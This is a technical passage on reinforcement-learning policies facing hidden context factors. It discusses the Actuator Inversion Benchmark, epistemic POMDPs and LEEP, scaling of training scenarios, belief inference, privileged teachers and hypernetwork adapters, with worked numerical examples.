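To measure the loss in trained policies, Benad and colleagues built a set of simulated control tasks, the Actuator Inversion Benchmark. Their main results cover 14 environments, each with two factors that vary between episodes but stay fixed within them. Five environments, classed as overlapping, vary only physical quantities such as mass, friction, gravity or motor strength. The other nine are classed as non-overlapping. Five of these reverse the controls in some contexts, and three swap two control channels, so that a command to a robot arm's shoulder moves its wrist. In the ninth, the state changes at a rate c₁a + c₂a², where a is the action, and the sign of c₁ determines which way the controller should push. This environment was classed as non-overlapping partly because memoryless policies scored poorly on it in earlier work, so another poor score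 there is weak evidence. The other classifications follow mainly from how the environments work.

Benad and colleagues trained each method on 20 contexts and repeated the training with 10 random seeds. They then ran each policy, without further learning, on the training contexts, on 20 new contexts from within the training range, and on 20 from outside it. Both wirings occur in all three sets, so only the continuous factors, such as mass or arm length, go outside the training range. The scores below combine all three sets and are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results.

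| Method | What the policy receives | Overlapping | Non-overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Current state | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Amago | State and history | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DMA | State and a context estimate from history | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DMA*-SH | State and a context estimate from history | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Concat | State and true context | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Benad and colleagues propose DMA*-SH, which uses its context estimate to generate some of the policy network's weights. DMA instead adds the estimate to the network's inputs.

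In the overlapping environments, domain randomization scores the same as Concat, so knowing the true context brings no average benefit with Concat's design. In the non-overlapping environments, domain randomization scores 0.33 lower than Concat. Amago, a recurrent agent that never receives the context, closes nearly all of that gap. The history therefore contained the missing information, and a policy with memory could use most of it.

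Besides having memory, Amago has many more parameters than domain randomization and uses a different learning algorithm, and these differences seem to matter. In WalkerGym, an overlapping environment with a simulated walking robot, Amago scores 4,601 on new contexts from within the training range, compared with 3,204 for domain randomization and 3,093 for Concat. Concat receives the true context, so knowing the context cannot explain Amago's lead over it. Comparing DMA with domain randomization is a better test of the context estimate, because both use the same learning algorithm. Adding a context estimate from history leaves the overlapping score at 0.71 and raises the non-overlapping score from 0.41 to 0.72.

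The compromise already appears on the training contexts, where domain randomization scores 0.79 in overlapping environments and 0.44 in non-overlapping ones. Its scores on new contexts within the training range are the same to two decimals, so the 0.35 gap between the two kinds of environment cannot come from a failure to generalize. Outside the range, the scores fall to 0.55 and 0.37. Concat also falls in overlapping environments, from 0.79 to 0.56, even though it receives the true context. Benad and colleagues' headline result, a 58 percent advantage for DMA*-SH over domain randomization outside the range, averages a 7 percent advantage in overlapping environments and a 97 percent advantage in non-overlapping ones.

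Comparing two tasks isolates the effect of reversed controls. Both require pushing a point mass across a plane to a goal, and the mass varies in both. When the other hidden factor is friction, domain randomization scores 72 out of 100 on new contexts within the training range, compared with 81 for DMA*-SH. When the other factor is reversed controls, domain randomization scores 17, compared with 66 for Amago and 78 for DMA*-SH.

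A compromise policy can score higher than 17. If the contexts split evenly between the two wirings, a policy that mastered one and failed completely with the other would score about 39. The symmetry in the lemma suggests why training did not find such a policy. Negating a policy leaves its average return unchanged, so at a policy that pushes equally in both directions, the average return has zero gradient toward mastering either wiring. An untrained network starts close to this balanced policy, where there is little gradient to guide training.

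In Walker, another simulated walking robot, plain domain randomization is enough, and adding memory because gravity is hidden would gain almost nothing. Gravity and motor strength each range from half to one and a half times their normal values during training. Over all three sets of contexts, domain randomization scores 798 out of 1,000, Concat 783, Amago 753 and DMA*-SH 806.

Memory also does not always help where it should. In Cartpole, which requires balancing a pole with controls that may be reversed, Amago scores 668 on new contexts from within the range, barely above domain randomization's 659, while DMA*-SH scores 972. DMA*-SH normally trains the network that generates the weights only to predict the machine's movements. When Benad and colleagues ran an ablation that also let the policy's learning signal change that network, returns fell to nearly zero in the non-overlapping environments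 they tested. Both versions had the same architecture and available information, so the difference came entirely from training.

### One value function for many scenes

Mixing scenarios can also make learning harder when the same policy would be best in all of them. Many policy-gradient methods judge an action by comparing the return that followed it with a prediction, V(s), from a second network. Subtracting the prediction doesn't change the average learning signal, but it removes noise. A network trained on all scenarios together predicts the average return over them, so the difference between an easy scenario and a hard one remains in the signal as noise. For a return R from state s,

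Var(R | s) = E[Var(R | s, c)] + Var(V(s, c)),

where V(s, c) is the expected return in scenario c. A separate prediction for each scenario removes the second term.

Suppose two houses have the same battery but solar arrays of different sizes. At midnight, the observed state is the same in both, but the expected return for the next day is 100 cents in one house and 20 in the other. A single prediction for both is the average, 60 cents. Every action in the first house then looks about 40 cents better than expected, and every action in the second about 40 cents worse. If the returns within each house have a variance of 100, the difference between return and prediction has a variance of 100 + 40² = 1,700 across the two houses. The learning algorithm therefore needs roughly 17 times as many episodes to estimate the effect of an action equally well, even if both houses should follow the same charging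 rule.

*Dynamic Value Estimation for Single-Task Multi-Scene Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the problem to the usual single-MDP model and shows that a separate value function for each scene gives the lowest possible variance. Because the values of different scenes tend to form clusters, it proposes a network that combines predictions for a few representative MDPs. Singh and Zheng (2020), in *Enhanced Scene Specificity with Sparse Dynamic Value Estimation*, point out that the agent usually doesn't know which scene it is in, even during training. They refine the method by pushing it to assign each scene to fewer clusters once the agent has explored most of the states. The common alternative is to collect more varied episodes by running many copies of the simulator in parallel. *Sparse Attention Guided Dynamic Value Estimation for Single-Task Multi-Scene Reinforcement Learning* (2021)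 notes that this uses more samples and hardware.

If the designer's simulator draws the scenario, the scenario's identity is known during training. The value network can take this identity as input even if the policy never does, because only the policy is needed at deployment. This reduces the noise, but the policy is still a compromise. A memoryless policy trained with perfect value estimates still maximizes the average return, and the lemma still applies to it if half of the machines are reversed.

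### Shared and specialized policies

A policy can train badly on a mixture even when it receives all the relevant information. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) studies environments that switch between several phases on a known schedule. Each phase has its own dynamics and rewards, and the policy always receives the active phase as input. Earlier work had found, but not explained, that training a separate policy for each phase sometimes works better than training one policy for all of them.

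If the networks are unrestricted, separate policies can do no more than a shared policy that takes the phase m as input. Given specialists π₀, π₁ and so on, a shared policy can reproduce them by setting π(a | s, m) = πₘ(a | s). Conversely, fixing the phase in any shared policy yields a set of specialists. The two designs therefore contain the same policies and have the same best return, so any difference in practice must come from finite networks, limited data or the training process.

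A shared policy can earn much less reward than specialists. In one of Loussouarn and colleagues' tests, two high-altitude platforms provide wireless coverage to a region 300 km across. The demand for service moves among 20 patterns, each lasting 500 steps. After 5 million training steps in total, the shared policy earns a reward of 26.2 per step and the specialists earn 43.3. After 20 million, they earn 30.1 and 46.7.

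Loussouarn and colleagues tested whether the shared network scored lower than the specialists because it was too small. Doubling its width lowered its score slightly. Using four hidden layers instead of two raised the score from 27.1 to 29.5, but using eight reduced it to 23.3. The specialists together still had far more parameters, so these tests do not rule out every effect of size. They also tested whether improving the policy for one phase made it worse for others. Two methods that remove such conflicts from the updates raised the score from 25.5 to about 28 or 29, still far below the specialists.

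The gain was small because the gradients for different phases were nearly perpendicular. The combined update worked against at most 2 percent of the phases, but when M gradients of equal length are perpendicular, the cosine of the angle between each one and their average is only 1/√M. The measured cosine fell from 0.68 with two phases to 0.20 with twenty, close to the predicted 0.71 and 0.22. Each update therefore helped most phases only slightly, an effect Loussouarn and colleagues call *gradient dilution*.

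Dilution is probably only part of the explanation. Loussouarn and colleagues also trained a single network to imitate the finished specialists, which avoids learning from noisy rewards. This network earned only 13.0 per step, while a larger one with more training earned 27.7. A single network of practical size apparently has trouble fitting all 20 behaviors well enough, even with good examples to copy.

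Specialists do not always outperform a shared policy, because each one learns from only part of the data. In a ten-phase pendulum task, Loussouarn and colleagues varied how far apart the phases' target angles were. When all the targets were identical, the shared policy averaged a reward of −1.4 per step and the specialists −6.0, because each specialist had only a tenth of the data. Quadrupling the total training closed the gap. With the targets as far apart as possible, the specialists did slightly better, at −1.60 compared with −1.69.

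Separately trained specialists can also leave the system in a bad position for the next phase. In a grid task, one goal gave a reward of 1 but trapped the agent behind a wall in the next phase, while another gave 0.9 and left its path clear. The shared policy chose the 0.9 goal in 96 percent of episodes, and the specialists chose it in 10 percent. Bad handoffs matter less when phases are longer. With the coverage platforms, which need up to 100 steps to reposition, the shared policy did better when phases lasted 100 steps, and the specialists did better at 500. If a scenario lasts for the whole episode, there are no handoffs, and the choice between a shared policy and specialists depends on how much the scenarios differ and how much data each specialist receives.

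### Telling a training problem from a hidden factor

A common experiment compares one policy trained on all scenarios with separate policies trained on each. The separate policies have an easier learning task, and they also have more information, because choosing the right one for each scenario requires knowing the scenario. If they perform better, the experiment cannot separate these two effects, so it cannot establish that a hidden factor is responsible.

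The memoryless policy and the specialists can each be compared with a single policy that receives the true context. If the context-aware policy does much better than the memoryless one, the hidden information matters. In the non-overlapping environments of the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, for example, the context-aware policy (Concat) scores 0.74 and the memoryless one (domain randomization) scores 0.41. If the specialists do much better than the context-aware policy, the remaining problem lies in training or network size. In Loussouarn and colleagues' coverage task, the shared policy already knew the phase, so a hidden phase could not have caused its deficit of about 17 per step.

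If a context-aware policy does no better than a memoryless one, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may have failed to use the context. If well-trained specialists do no better either, the factor probably doesn't affect the best achievable return by much. Giving the memoryless policy more data or a larger network is less informative. If its return doesn't improve, the cause could be a hidden factor, which sets a limit that neither change can overcome, or a training problem, which neither change solved in the coverage task.

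Another test is to run each specialist in the other scenarios. Loussouarn and colleagues define the difference between phases this way. If the specialists do well everywhere, one policy can serve all the scenarios, but a compromise may still exist even if they do badly. For example, at a distance of s from the target, the specialist for the weak cart motor pushes −s. On the strong motor, this policy changes the distance to −2s, then 4s, and so on without limit. The compromise push of −0.4s brings both carts to the target.

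## Why a finite set of training scenarios leaves the policy unprepared for new ones

A policy can receive every relevant input and master all of its training scenarios, yet do badly in a new scenario from the same simulator. It has learned what its inputs imply in the training scenarios, but a limited number of scenarios doesn't determine what those inputs imply in others. Ghosh and colleagues argued in 2021 that this uncertainty makes deployment a partially observed problem, even when the policy observes the full state.

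Their example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. At the entrance it sees a hand-drawn map that unambiguously shows where the otters are. The robot can follow the map, or it can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which succeeds 95 percent of the time in any zoo. Following the map always works in the training zoos, because a neural network can memorize what each training map means, so training favors the map. But if the network misreads more than 5 percent of new maps, the robot would do better in new zoos by peeking.

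The map already contains the answer, but the robot can't read this particular drawing, so a better camera would not help. With enough training zoos, the robot would learn to read almost any map, and following the map would become the better strategy in new zoos too.

### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues model this idea in three steps. They start with a *prior*, a probability distribution P(M) over the MDPs that might describe the world. Each M covers every scenario, so in the zoo example it specifies what every possible map means. They then use the training evidence D to update the prior to a *posterior*, P(M | D). The MDPs that remain plausible match on the training scenarios but can differ on the others. Finally, each test episode begins with a random draw of M from the posterior. M stays fixed until the episode ends, and the policy never observes it.

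The result is a POMDP whose full state is (M, s) and whose observation is s. Its transition probabilities are

p((M′, s′) | (M, s), a) = p_M(s′ | s, a) if M′ = M, and 0 otherwise.

"Epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The epistemic POMDP is mathematically similar to the latent MDP, in which one of several MDPs is chosen at random for each episode. The active MDP really does change between episodes in a latent MDP, whereas the epistemic POMDP has only one true environment, and the random draw represents what the agent still doesn't know about it after training.

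The central proposition is that if the true MDP comes from the prior, the expected test return of any policy π equals its return in the epistemic POMDP:

J_po(π) = E[J_M(π) | D].

The equality holds because both sides average the return J_M(π) over the posterior, so the best policy for the epistemic POMDP also has the highest expected test return. Ordinary training instead maximizes return in the training scenarios, which can lead to a different policy.

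### Guessing the label of a picture

Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its label. A correct label ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong label gives a reward of -1, and the agent tries again with the same picture, up to 20 guesses. They trained a deep Q-learning agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones.

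The agent learned to give each picture a fixed label. That is optimal in an MDP, where the picture determines the label. But if the label is wrong for a new picture, the agent repeats it until time runs out. Training did not prevent this, because an agent that labels every training picture correctly on the first try never needs a second guess.

Ghosh and colleagues compared this agent with two alternatives. One guesses at random after a first mistake, and the other tries labels in order from most to least likely. All three perform equally well in training, but both alternatives do better than the original agent on new pictures.

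A small calculation shows how large the differences can be. Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36. The expected number of wrong guesses, with the limit of 20, is then:

| Policy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guesses "shirt" | 7.2 |
| Guesses any of the ten labels at random | 7.9 |
| Guesses "shirt", then any of the ten labels at random | 3.2 |
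| Guesses "shirt" with probability 4/7 and "coat" with probability 3/7 | 0.96 |
| Guesses "shirt", then "coat" | 0.36 |

Elimination is the best policy, but it needs memory. The fourth policy is the best memoryless one. It chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the label's posterior probability, a rule that Ghosh and colleagues derive for undiscounted rewards. Here the square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the policy chooses the two labels with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7.

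If the episode ended after one guess, the best policy would be to guess "shirt" every time. Ordinary image classification allows only one guess, so it needs neither memory nor randomness. In reinforcement learning, an agent can see that its first choice failed and try something else.

### What the best policy looks like

The policy with the highest expected test return generally needs memory, because what has happened so far in the episode is evidence about M. The best memoryless policy is generally stochastic. The picture example illustrates both points, which follow from standard results about POMDPs.

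A third consequence is that a policy can be optimal in almost every plausible environment and still have a poor expected return. Suppose a battery controller's state includes the battery's model number, and the controller encounters a model that was not in its training set. If slow charging counts as zero, charging this model quickly earns €1 an hour in 95 percent of the plausible environments and causes €40 of damage an hour in the other 5 percent. An episode lasts ten hours.

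Always charging quickly is optimal in 95 percent of the plausible environments, but its expected return is 10 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 40) = −€10.50. Tossing a coin every hour to choose between quick and slow charging loses half as much on average, €5.25, and always charging slowly loses nothing. The best policy charges quickly for one hour and continues only if there is no damage, for an expected return of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = €7.50. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that a policy can be optimal with a probability as close to 1 as desired and still do worse than choosing actions at random.

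The best memoryless policy may even take only actions that are wrong in every plausible environment. In the earlier example, if scenarios A and B are equally likely, the best memoryless policy is to always play safe, which is wrong in both.

The best memoryless policy is often random, but adding randomness everywhere can fail badly. Many algorithms do this through *entropy regularization*, which rewards the policy for keeping its action probabilities spread out. In problems like the labeling task, it happens to give the right answer for one particular posterior. Ghosh and colleagues show how it fails on a branching path where the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or far right end, and reaching a wrong end sends the agent back to the start.

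The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first junction and then keeps going the same way. It reaches the goal in half of its attempts. If it also took a wrong turn with 10 percent probability at each of the 19 later junctions, it would succeed in only 0.5 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 7 percent. Randomness helps at the first junction because the agent doesn't know which way to go, but it lowers the success rate at later junctions.

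### LEEP and the Procgen tests

Nobody can compute the posterior over all possible versions of a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues proposed an approximation called LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It trains several policies, each on a different sample of the training levels, and treats each sample as one plausible environment. It draws the samples with replacement, so a sample of 200 from 200 levels contains about 127 different ones.

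The combined policy takes, for each action, the highest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and another goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy goes each way half of the time. If both go left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. Its behavior is therefore more random where the policies differ. Training also penalizes each policy for differing from the combined one.

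A theorem supports this design by showing that, if the penalty is large enough, the best solution to the joint training problem is also optimal for the approximate epistemic POMDP. But with rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty's weight would have to be in the thousands. Ghosh and colleagues used a weight of 1 and a slightly different penalty, so the theorem motivates LEEP but does not guarantee its performance.

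Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with PPO on four Procgen games, training on 200 levels and testing on the full range of levels. LEEP used four policies but the same total number of game steps as PPO. It had higher test returns in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same return in Bigfish. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO clearly overfit the training levels. Its test return fell during training and ended below that of the untrained network, while LEEP's did not decline.

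*Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) reports test returns after 25 million steps, halfway through the original runs. The comparison includes a PPO agent with a recurrent network that summarizes the episode so far.

| Method | Maze | Heist | Bigfish | Dodgeball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.11 | 2.84 | 3.89 | 1.68 |
| PPO with recurrent summary | 5.25 | 2.83 | 2.74 | 1.57 |
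| LEEP | 6.53 | 3.73 | 4.16 | 1.69 |

At this stage LEEP's lead is clear only in Maze and Heist, and the Heist scores are low in absolute terms. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found that pressing buttons at random scores 3.15 on new Heist levels. The comparison is rough because the test levels and procedures differ, but PPO appears to have learned nothing useful for new Heist levels, and LEEP only a little.

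The gains also do not prove that LEEP works for the reason its designers gave. In their tests, a set of independent policies without the penalty beat PPO but fell short of LEEP, so part of the benefit comes from using several networks. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation for that part in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. They train several fresh networks to imitate one finished policy and average their outputs. Under certain symmetry assumptions, they prove a bound on test performance that improves with the number of networks, and the proof does not involve uncertainty about the environment.

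### Random play as a yardstick

Keshari's experiments also give evidence on whether a policy should act randomly in new levels. A trained network outputs a probability for every action, and a tester can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. This choice can affect the score more than the training method does. In the game Miner, the same networks score 5.93 on new levels when they sample and 0.60 when they always take the most likely action, compared with 1.17 for random play.

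The deterministic version of the Miner policy scores only about 1.2 even on its training levels, so unfamiliar levels cannot be the main problem. Unfinished training is a likelier cause, since these networks had trained for only 8 million steps. The policy may also be repeating a mistake that a random one would escape, as in the labeling experiment. Keshari suggests this explanation but does not test it separately from other causes. In Fruitbot, the deterministic policy scores higher than the random one on new levels, 25.79 to 22.89. These mixed results fit the theoretical point that randomness does not always help.

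Heist is a clearer example of overfitting. After 25 million steps, with many more copies of the game running in parallel, the sampled policy scores 6.94 on the 200 training levels, about twice the score of random play. On new levels it scores 3.00, which is statistically indistinguishable from random play.

### How many scenarios, and what kind

Training on more levels is the obvious remedy, and recent experiments show how much it can help. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) trained PPO agents on between 100 and 50,000 computer-generated levels of Super Mario Bros. and tested them on 1,000 new levels, selected for having plenty of coins and enemies. Some agents were rewarded only for finishing the level, some for finishing and killing enemies, and some for finishing and collecting items.

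| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 20.2% |
| 1,000 | 46.2% | 54.0% | 53.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.0% | 82.3% | 75.1% |
| 50,000 | 64.8% | 68.0% | 85.5% |

The percentages show how many of the new levels the agent won at least once in ten attempts. On average, a tenfold increase in training levels multiplied the odds of winning by 3.7 for the runner, 2.8 for the killer and 4.3 for the collector. But from 10,000 to 50,000 levels, the runner hardly improved and the killer got worse. All agents trained for the same total time, so those with 50,000 levels saw each one less often. Arimura and colleagues suggest that the killer's riskier style may need more practice per level.

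Allowing ten attempts per level also makes the agents look more reliable than they are. A runner that wins 64.8 percent of levels at least once might win anywhere from 10 to 65 percent of single attempts, depending on how its successes are spread over the levels. The single-attempt rate matters more for a grid operator, who usually gets only one attempt at a given day.

The number of training scenarios matters even when the policy knows which scenario it is in. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) tests this with about 1,000 simulated robots that have two, four or six legs, a fifth of them held out for testing. The researchers trained a specialist policy for each training robot, then trained a single network to imitate the specialists. This network receives a description of the robot's body, so the body is not a hidden factor. Using all of the training robots instead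 of 5 percent of them can double the network's reward on new robots.

The benefit of adding bodies leveled off at about 100 for robots with four or six legs, but continued throughout the tested range for humanoids, which are harder to control. Adding bodies also helped more than collecting more data on a small fixed set. The number of scenarios a designer needs therefore depends on the task, and a figure from one robot may not apply to another.

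A policy can perform better in deployment if it trains on varied scenarios than if it trains only on the kind it will face. *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a controller that carries out a hydroelectric storage plant's daily schedule. One version trained only on 2,000 schedules from the planner it would work with, and another trained on those plus seven kinds of artificial schedule. In tests on the planner's own schedules, the second version earned $261 a day more. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar benefit for language models, which did better on mathematics tests when 20,000 training problems came from four kinds of coding task instead of one.

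Training scenarios do not need every kind of variety. *Witness* (2026) reports that a model trained on fixed levels of puzzle games also improved on new levels with the same rules, and concludes that designers should vary the rules rather than the levels. The model could already complete some levels before this training, which may be why it needed less variety than a network trained from scratch.

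Weltevrede and colleagues' theory ties the value of varied training scenarios to how well they cover the range of possible ones. In one example, a robot arm reaches for a goal, and its shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around that goal. With four evenly spaced training positions, a new position is at most 45 degrees from a familiar one. With eight, it is at most 22.5 degrees away. The bound on test performance tightens as this maximum distance shrinks, so crowding eight positions into one quarter of the circle would help little, because much of the circle would still be far from any of them. Weltevrede and colleagues also find that imitating the policy in more varied states from the same training scenarios helps, which is useful when new scenarios are hard to obtain.

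### What depends on the prior

The proposition about expected test return holds only if the prior is correct, and in practice nobody knows the prior. In the battery example, testing the fast charger for an hour is worthwhile if the chance of damage is below 20 percent. At the assumed 5 percent, the policy would earn €7.50 on average. If the true chance were 30 percent, it would lose €5 on average, and always charging slowly would be better.

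Even with a correct prior, the proposition concerns an average over plausible environments, and the operator has only one of them. If fast charging does damage this battery model, a policy that forgets everything between episodes will cause €40 of damage in every episode, while an operator who kept records would pay that only once, to discover the problem.

LEEP's estimate of the posterior has a related weakness. Every sample consists of training levels, so no sample can contain a danger that is absent from all the training levels. The policies may still disagree in a situation none of them trained on, because they trained on different samples and started from different random weights, but how much they disagree need not reflect how likely the danger is.

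Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) show in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that such estimates are useful but fragile. Their agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot experiment during training. In the simplest test, it faces two slot machines, and the records cover only the first, which pays out half of the time. A set of neural networks disagrees about ten times as much about the second machine as about the first. An agent penalized heavily enough for uncertainty always plays the first machine. An agent trained on the epistemic POMDP tries the second machine for a while and then chooses between the two.

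Over 100 plays, the experimenting agent loses slightly if the second machine is worse and gains much more if it is better. But the records contain nothing about the second machine, so the networks' predictions about it are effectively a prior. If all the networks had happened to predict a low payout, the agent would have had no reason to try it. On 33 larger datasets, Ni and colleagues' method was about as good as the leading cautious methods overall, and it did best where the records came from poor policies, which left more to discover.

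Training on more scenarios makes the policy depend less on the prior, because evidence replaces guesses. Once the training set includes the new battery model, the controller can learn whether fast charging is safe, and the choice of prior hardly matters. This helps with scenarios like those in training, but adding scenarios from the same range provides little evidence about conditions outside it.

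### More scenarios do not reveal a hidden factor

The epistemic POMDP and the single-MDP argument both imply that a policy may need memory, so they are easy to confuse. Rahme distinguishes them using the recurrent agent in the Procgen table. Its network could identify the training level with more than 99 percent accuracy, yet its test returns were no better than PPO's. The picture on the screen already shows which level the agent is in, but the agent hasn't learned how to play a level it has never seen, and training on familiar levels gives it no incentive to use its memory to learn how.

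A different problem arises when the controller lacks information about its current scenario, as with a robot that has no friction sensor or the cart whose motor may be wired backwards. Training on more carts improves the controller's estimate of how many have reversed wiring, but it still needs a sensor or the result of an earlier push to determine whether the current cart is one of them.

The two problems also produce different results. A policy trained on too few scenarios does well in training but badly on new scenarios from the same distribution, as in Heist. Adding scenarios is a sensible response to that pattern. When a factor is hidden, the policy can do equally badly on training and new scenarios, as domain randomization did in Benad and colleagues' non-overlapping environments, and adding scenarios is then a poor response.

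A controller can have too few training scenarios and also lack information about a hidden factor. More scenarios cannot replace memory when a factor is hidden, but they can make memory more useful, because a history-based policy must learn from its training scenarios what different histories mean. In *Latent learning* (2025), an agent that could look up past experiences did not generalize well when trained on 100 maps instead of 3,072. In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025), a recurrent robot controller's advantage over its baseline on new robots grew as the number of training robots increased from 25 to 100.

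## Inferring the hidden factor from recent history

A policy that cannot measure a hidden factor can often infer it from the results of its own actions, either exactly with Bayes' rule or approximately with a trained neural network.

### Updating a belief from noisy payments

In the ten-step example with scenarios A and B, a single try revealed the scenario. Suppose the rewards are noisy instead. Action 1 gives +1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and -1 otherwise. Action 2 has these probabilities reversed, and the safe action still gives 0.2 in both scenarios.

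The policy starts with a belief of 0.5 in A and tries action 1, which pays +1. The new belief is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A second success raises the belief in A to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. If the third try fails, the belief falls back to 0.8. Each success of action 1 multiplies the odds of A by 4 and each failure divides them by 4, so the policy only has to remember how many more results have favored one scenario than the other.

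If the policy assigns probability b to scenario A, action 1 earns 1.2b − 0.6 on average, which is more than the safe action earns when b is above 2/3. When b is 1/2, action 1 earns nothing on average, but its result helps the policy choose later actions. Dynamic programming over the belief shows that trying it is then worthwhile if at least three steps remain. Over ten steps, the best policy earns about 4.4 on average, compared with 2 for always taking the safe action and 6 for a policy that knows the scenario.

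Some uncertainty is not worth removing. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026), which deals with hidden changes in a system's dynamics, separates uncertainty that affects the return achievable on a task from uncertainty that does not. In the earlier balancing task, for example, a controller may not need to know the pole's weight.

### Learned substitutes for the belief

Bayes' rule requires the transition probabilities of every candidate scenario, and a continuous factor such as friction has infinitely many candidates. A recurrent policy replaces the belief with a list of numbers, the hidden state h, which a neural network updates at every step:

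hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁).

The policy chooses its action based on hₜ. During deployment, the network's weights stay frozen and only h changes. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) names RL² as the first landmark among such memory-based learners. A transformer policy serves the same purpose but processes the recorded steps directly.

A network trained only on reward learns to track the hidden factor only as far as doing so raises the return. It can also learn to test for the factor, because the benefit of a test appears in later rewards. But reward alone is a weak learning signal. In the experiments in *METTA* (2026), VariBAD, a method that maintains an explicit estimate of the task, improved slowly, probably because rewards were sparse and provided little evidence about the task until exploration succeeded.

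Predicting the next state gives a training target at every step, even when the reward is zero. An *encoder* trained this way compresses recent transitions into a short code, which the policy receives along with the current state. In *TEA*, Ormancı, Swazinna and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method on balancing a pole on a cart. Their encoder learns to compress sequences of 16 states and the actions between them into four numbers, from which the sequences are reconstructed. They trained a policy on records from five carts and ran it on ten new ones with different masses and pole lengths. Appending the code to the state raised the average return from 48.7 to 63.7. The return doubled on two of the new carts and hardly changed on two others.

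The encoder computed the code for each new cart from five recorded sequences, 80 states in total. In this task the return equals the number of steps before the pole falls, so the encoder needed more data than an average episode provides. The experiment therefore shows that a code can describe a new system, but not that a policy can infer that code before the pole falls.

A simulator also provides the factor's true value, so a designer can train the encoder to output it directly. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) compares a policy that uses such an encoder to one trained with ordinary domain randomization. It notes that an influential earlier design of this kind had been evaluated only in simulation.

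### Teachers that know too much

Access to the simulator's true parameters also makes it possible to train a teacher that receives them and then a student that receives only history. Murillo-González and Liu describe a well-known version from robotics, Rapid Motor Adaptation. In the first stage, one network compresses the true parameters into a code, and reinforcement learning trains a policy that receives this code. In the second stage, another network learns to reproduce the code from a fixed window of past states and actions. On the real robot, the second network replaces the first. A later version adds a third stage, which retrains the policy on the estimated codes so that it tolerates their errors.

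Teachers are popular because they make learning easier. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that in controlled comparisons on simulated robots, copying an expert teacher converged faster than reinforcement learning without privileged information. Such reinforcement learning had failed altogether in some earlier work on locomotion.

However, *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) points out that when a teacher acts on information the student lacks, the student can learn only the average of the teacher's actions. Suppose that in the noise-free version of scenarios A and B, the wrong action gives a reward of −20, and a gauge reveals the scenario for a penalty of 0.5 and one step. The teacher already knows the scenario and never reads the gauge, so a student that copies the teacher doesn't learn to read it. The student takes actions 1 and 2 equally often on the first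 step, for an average reward of −9.5. That first reward reveals the scenario, so the student earns 9 over the remaining steps, for an average total of −0.5. A policy that reads the gauge first earns 8.5, and playing safe earns 2.

*RAIL* (2026) addresses this by restricting the teacher to a representation containing only information the student can also obtain. In the example, reinforcement learning would then reward the teacher for reading the gauge. A similar problem arises when designers reuse recordings of an adaptive policy as training data. *Physical AI* (2026) advises storing the inferred context with each example, because an action that was right for a heavy payload becomes a wrong label if the record omits the payload.

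### From a window of transitions to policy weights

The best-performing method in the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, DMA*-SH, combines an encoder trained by prediction with a policy whose weights depend on the code the encoder produces. Benad and colleagues keep a sliding window of the last 24 transitions in their simplest tasks and the last 128 in the others. Each transition contains a state, an action and the resulting change in state. The encoder draws a random fifth of the transitions, about 25 from the longer window, and processes them in random order. During training it also blanks out 40 percent of the state, action and change vectors, so that the code does not depend too heavily on any one of them.

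A recurrent network takes these entries as input and outputs a code z of eight numbers. A normalization step splits the code into two groups of four and makes the numbers in each group positive and add up to 1. This keeps the code from growing without limit during training.

The code then enters a second network, called a *hypernetwork* because its outputs are the weights of other networks. It generates the weights of a small module, the adapter, which sits just before the output of three networks: one that predicts the next change in state, the policy, and the value function. If x is the list of 256 features that one of these networks has computed, the adapter changes it to

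x + U(z) · ReLU(D(z) · x),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix D(z) reduces the 256 features to 32, and U(z) expands them to 256 again. Both matrices come from the hypernetwork, so they change whenever the code does.

A single loss, the squared difference between the predicted and actual change in state, trains both the encoder and the hypernetwork. The policy and value function use the adapter that the hypernetwork generates, but training them does not change the hypernetwork. Benad and colleagues argue that this separation matters most when the controls may be reversed. Early in training, a wrong guess about the direction of the controls makes the policy fail completely, so the rewards give poor guidance, whereas every transition shows which way the machine moved.

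The training procedure fills each window with the results of random actions before the policy takes over. A real machine would need some equivalent source of initial data.

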